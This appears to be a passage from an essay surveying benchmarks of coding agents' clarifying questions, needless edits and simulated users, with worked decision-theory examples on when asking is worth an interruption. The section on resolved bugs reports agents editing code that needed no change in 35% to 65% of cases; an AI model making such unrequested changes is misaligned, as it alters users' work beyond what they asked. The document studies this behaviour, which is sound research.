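| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

Encouraging the models to ask made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more often in both cases, but made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two cases apart. These models are old, so the table is better evidence that the instructions matter than of how often current agents ask.

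When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the short reports, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. But the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a person reporting a bug often wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the tasks for which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, but part of the benefit of asking could have come from help finding the right files rather than from a clearer goal.

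The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they got similar amounts of information. An agent can find the callers of `f` by searching the project, so it should save its questions for the user's preferences.

*LHAW* extends the design to long tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. A model lists the pieces of information in a task description and estimates how essential and guessable each one is. The researchers delete one or two pieces and run agents on the shortened task several times. They call the task outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the results vary, and benign if every run reaches the same successful result.

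This check also catches deletions that create a different task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" might become "Find me all users". An agent that returns every user has followed the new request but fails the original tests, so *LHAW* leaves such cases out.

The final set has 285 shortened tasks. For the 100 from SWE-bench Pro, the table shows the share that each model solved in at least one of three runs:

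| Model | Runs in which it asked | Solved without a user | Solved with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 gained far more than the others. Gemini 3 Flash's score changed by a point even though it never asked a question, so small differences here may be noise. Asking rarely was also sometimes correct, because 35 of the 100 tasks were benign.

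### Separating misunderstandings from bad code

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses 163 bug fixes and new features from Python and Java projects to try to distinguish misunderstood requests from faulty code. Each task has a reference plan, a set of tests and a list of requirements that the original request left implicit. In one task, a program wrongly removes spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The implicit requirement is that the fix must not change how the program imports comma-separated files.

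The agents had no user to ask, so "clarification" here means working out the implicit requirements from the project. A model judge decided from the record of each run whether the agent had done so. For failed runs, the judge also named the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. The judge agreed with people on 46 of 50 sampled failures.

Across 18 combinations of agent software and model, agents solved 31.5% of tasks on average. Depending on the combination, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed because of a missed requirement, which was usually the largest category. This is partly because the scoring rule counts only the first failure, so an agent that misses a requirement and also writes a bug is recorded as having missed the requirement.

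Still, the separate scores show differences that a pass rate does not. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent programs Codex and Claude Code solved similar shares of tasks, 40.5% and 39.3%. Claude Code missed requirements more often than Codex (40.5% of runs versus 26.4%) but made coding errors less often (7.4% versus 23.9%).

The planning scores are harder to interpret. OpenCode, another agent program, solved the most tasks on average (33.0%) but covered the fewest points of the reference plans. For example, its runs covered 31.1% of the points about how to implement a change, against 64.5% for Claude Code. OpenCode may write down less of its plan, and a judge that reads the record can't give credit for intentions the agent never states.

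### When the right response is to change nothing

Sometimes an agent should neither ask nor edit. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents bug reports from SWE-bench Verified in three situations. In *novel* tasks, the bug was still present. In *partial* tasks, a weaker model had already attempted a fix that didn't work. In *resolved* tasks, the developer's fix was already in place, so the correct response was to leave the program alone, though agents could still edit tests, comments and documentation.

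On 200 resolved tasks, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and agent software. The instructions had a large effect on how often they left the code alone:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6, resolved | GPT-5.4 mini, resolved | Sonnet 4.6, partial | GPT-5.4 mini, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| "Please edit the codebase" to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | – | – |
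| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

A high figure is good for resolved tasks but bad for partial ones, where the code still needed repair. Telling agents that they could leave the code alone reduced needless edits but also made them more likely to accept a faulty fix.

Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but under the first of these it often edited the code anyway. Its main difficulty was therefore in treating "no change" as an acceptable result, rather than in noticing that the work was done. More reasoning effort had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini.

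The request to edit the codebase adds little meaning, since a bug report already implies that someone wants a fix. Yet it lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct inaction by 24 percentage points, with no clear effect on how many unfixed bugs either model solved. An ordinary benchmark contains only unfixed bugs, so its pass rate would not have shown this sensitivity to wording.

GPT-5.1 extensively edited Peitek and colleagues' well-written files, which suggests that the same problem could easily arise with readability. Gloaguen and colleagues could use tests to confirm that a bug was gone, but a similar benchmark for refactoring would need code that its intended readers agree should be left as it is.

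### What a question is worth

According to *LHAW*, an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of interrupting the user, delaying the work and losing some of the user's trust. The paper leaves the full calculation to future work, but decision theory has a standard method for it:

net value = expected satisfaction after asking − expected satisfaction with the best guess − cost of the interruption

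Take the question "may I rename `f`?" Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user would welcome a new name and a 40% chance that the name has to stay because other code depends on it. The user's satisfaction with each result, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, is:

| | New name welcome (60%) | Name has to stay (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model renames `f` | 100 | 20 |
| Model keeps `f` | 80 | 100 |

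Without asking, renaming gives an expected satisfaction of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and keeping the name gives 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88, so keeping it is the better guess. If the model asks and the user answers correctly, satisfaction is 100 either way, a gain of 12 points before counting the interruption. If the interruption lowers satisfaction by 5 points, the net gain is 7 and the model should ask. If the user is in a meeting and the interruption lowers satisfaction by 15, the model should keep the name and mention the choice afterwards.

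Entropy alone is not enough to decide when a model should ask, because the answer to a less uncertain question can be worth more. If the chance that a new name is welcome were 50%, uncertainty would be at its maximum of 1 bit and the answer would be worth 10 points. At 80%, uncertainty is lower (0.72 bits), but the answer is worth 16 points because renaming and keeping the name are then equally good guesses.

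The value of the answer also depends on how much damage a wrong guess does. Suppose the agent can find and update every caller, so that an unwanted new name is only a small annoyance and scores 90 instead of 20. With the same 60% chance as before, renaming without asking gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. The answer is then worth 4 points, less than the 5-point penalty for interrupting, so the agent should rename without asking.

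An evaluator could estimate the value of a model's questions by running the same tasks with and without a user and subtracting a cost for each question. *LHAW* has some of the necessary data. In 300 runs on tasks that involve using software tools, its researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive or that the user was waiting to help:

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in average task progress |
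|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 124 questions to the executive each added about 40 points of progress on one task (16.7 × 300 / 124), and the 142 extra questions to the more available user each added about 19 (8.9 × 300 / 142). If an interruption is as bad for the user as losing 30 points of progress on a task, the extra questions weren't worth asking, even though they raised the score. *LHAW* reports the average gain per question, which makes this drop less visible. Nobody has measured how much the interruptions would burden real users.

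### What a simulated user leaves out

Deleting a sentence from a clear task doesn't reproduce the situation of a user who is still undecided, because the simulated user has the sentence and can repeat it. Suppose a real user's answer about renaming `f` matches what they will later prefer only 80% of the time. If the model follows the answer, expected satisfaction is

0.48 × 100 + 0.12 × 80 + 0.32 × 100 + 0.08 × 20 = 91.2

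The first two terms cover users who would welcome a new name and who answer yes and no, respectively. The last two cover users who need the old name and who answer no and yes, respectively. The answer is now worth 3.2 points instead of 12, so with a 5-point penalty for interrupting, the model shouldn't ask. It might do better to show the user two short versions of `f` and let them choose.

Simulated users also answer too readily. They are always available, and they don't get annoyed or misremember their own code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than real people. In *LHAW*, the simulated user answers only questions about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement, so its replies help the agent by showing which details matter.

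*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) simulates the user with a language model that has a personality and a limit on reply length, which are meant to make it more realistic. In one dialogue, GPT-5 asked a long list of questions and the simulated user answered only two. GPT-5 never followed up on the expected behaviour for bad input and then implemented it wrongly. People who checked 120 dialogues found that the simulated user stayed faithful to the problem report, pursued its goal and respected its limits in 97.5% of them. This shows that it followed its instructions, but real users may be less consistent.

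Other benchmarks have the user reveal requirements gradually. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user inspects the agent's work and asks for revisions, which roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. The agents often forgot earlier requirements or introduced bugs, so better questions alone wouldn't have solved the problem. *SWE-Together* (2026) bases its simulated users on real coding sessions, and human annotators couldn't reliably tell the simulated dialogues from real ones. But *SWE-Together* works best when the user's goals are clearly defined, which excludes much of what makes a readability request difficult.

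The main problem for refactoring is that the hidden original task supplies a right answer. If a model in *ClarEval* asked "do you prefer a loop or a comprehension?", the scripted reply would probably be to follow best practices, and the question would receive no credit, though it may be the most useful one to ask about `f`. *LHAW*'s filter has a similar effect. A refactoring request is still complete after "keep the loop" is deleted, so the filter could discard it as a new task if agents consistently chose a comprehension.

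Vijayvargiya and colleagues excluded naturally vague problem reports for a related reason. Without a verified complete version of a report, they couldn't tell whether an agent had improved by resolving the vagueness or for some other reason. An evaluation of open requests would instead need real people to make requests, answer the model's questions and judge the results. The evaluator could randomly decide when the model may ask questions, then compare users' satisfaction when it could ask and when it couldn't.

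### Evidence from real users

The best available evidence comes from recorded sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026), which describes the collection that Kim and colleagues used, reports that agents rarely stop for clarification. King and Flanigan, citing the same work, put the rate at 1% to 2%. In these sessions, users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns and objected to their output in 45.7%, often with corrections or reports of failures.

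A question might have prevented some of those objections, but the figures don't show how many. A user who reports a crash is objecting to a bug, which no question about preferences would have prevented. Other users may have formed their preferences only after seeing the code. *SWE-chat* describes users as often very particular about what they want and how they want it done, which at least suggests that many have preferences an agent could ask about.

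The wording of a request may give an agent little warning that something is undecided. Kim and colleagues classified the style of real first requests and found that most were casual commands in a confident tone. A developer can confidently write "refactor this for readability" without having considered whether the agent may rename `f`.

The people who answered questions in Mu and colleagues' experiment were not asking for changes to their own code. None of these studies randomly varied whether an agent could ask real developers about their own projects, so there is still no measurement of how much questions would improve developers' satisfaction after accounting for the interruptions.
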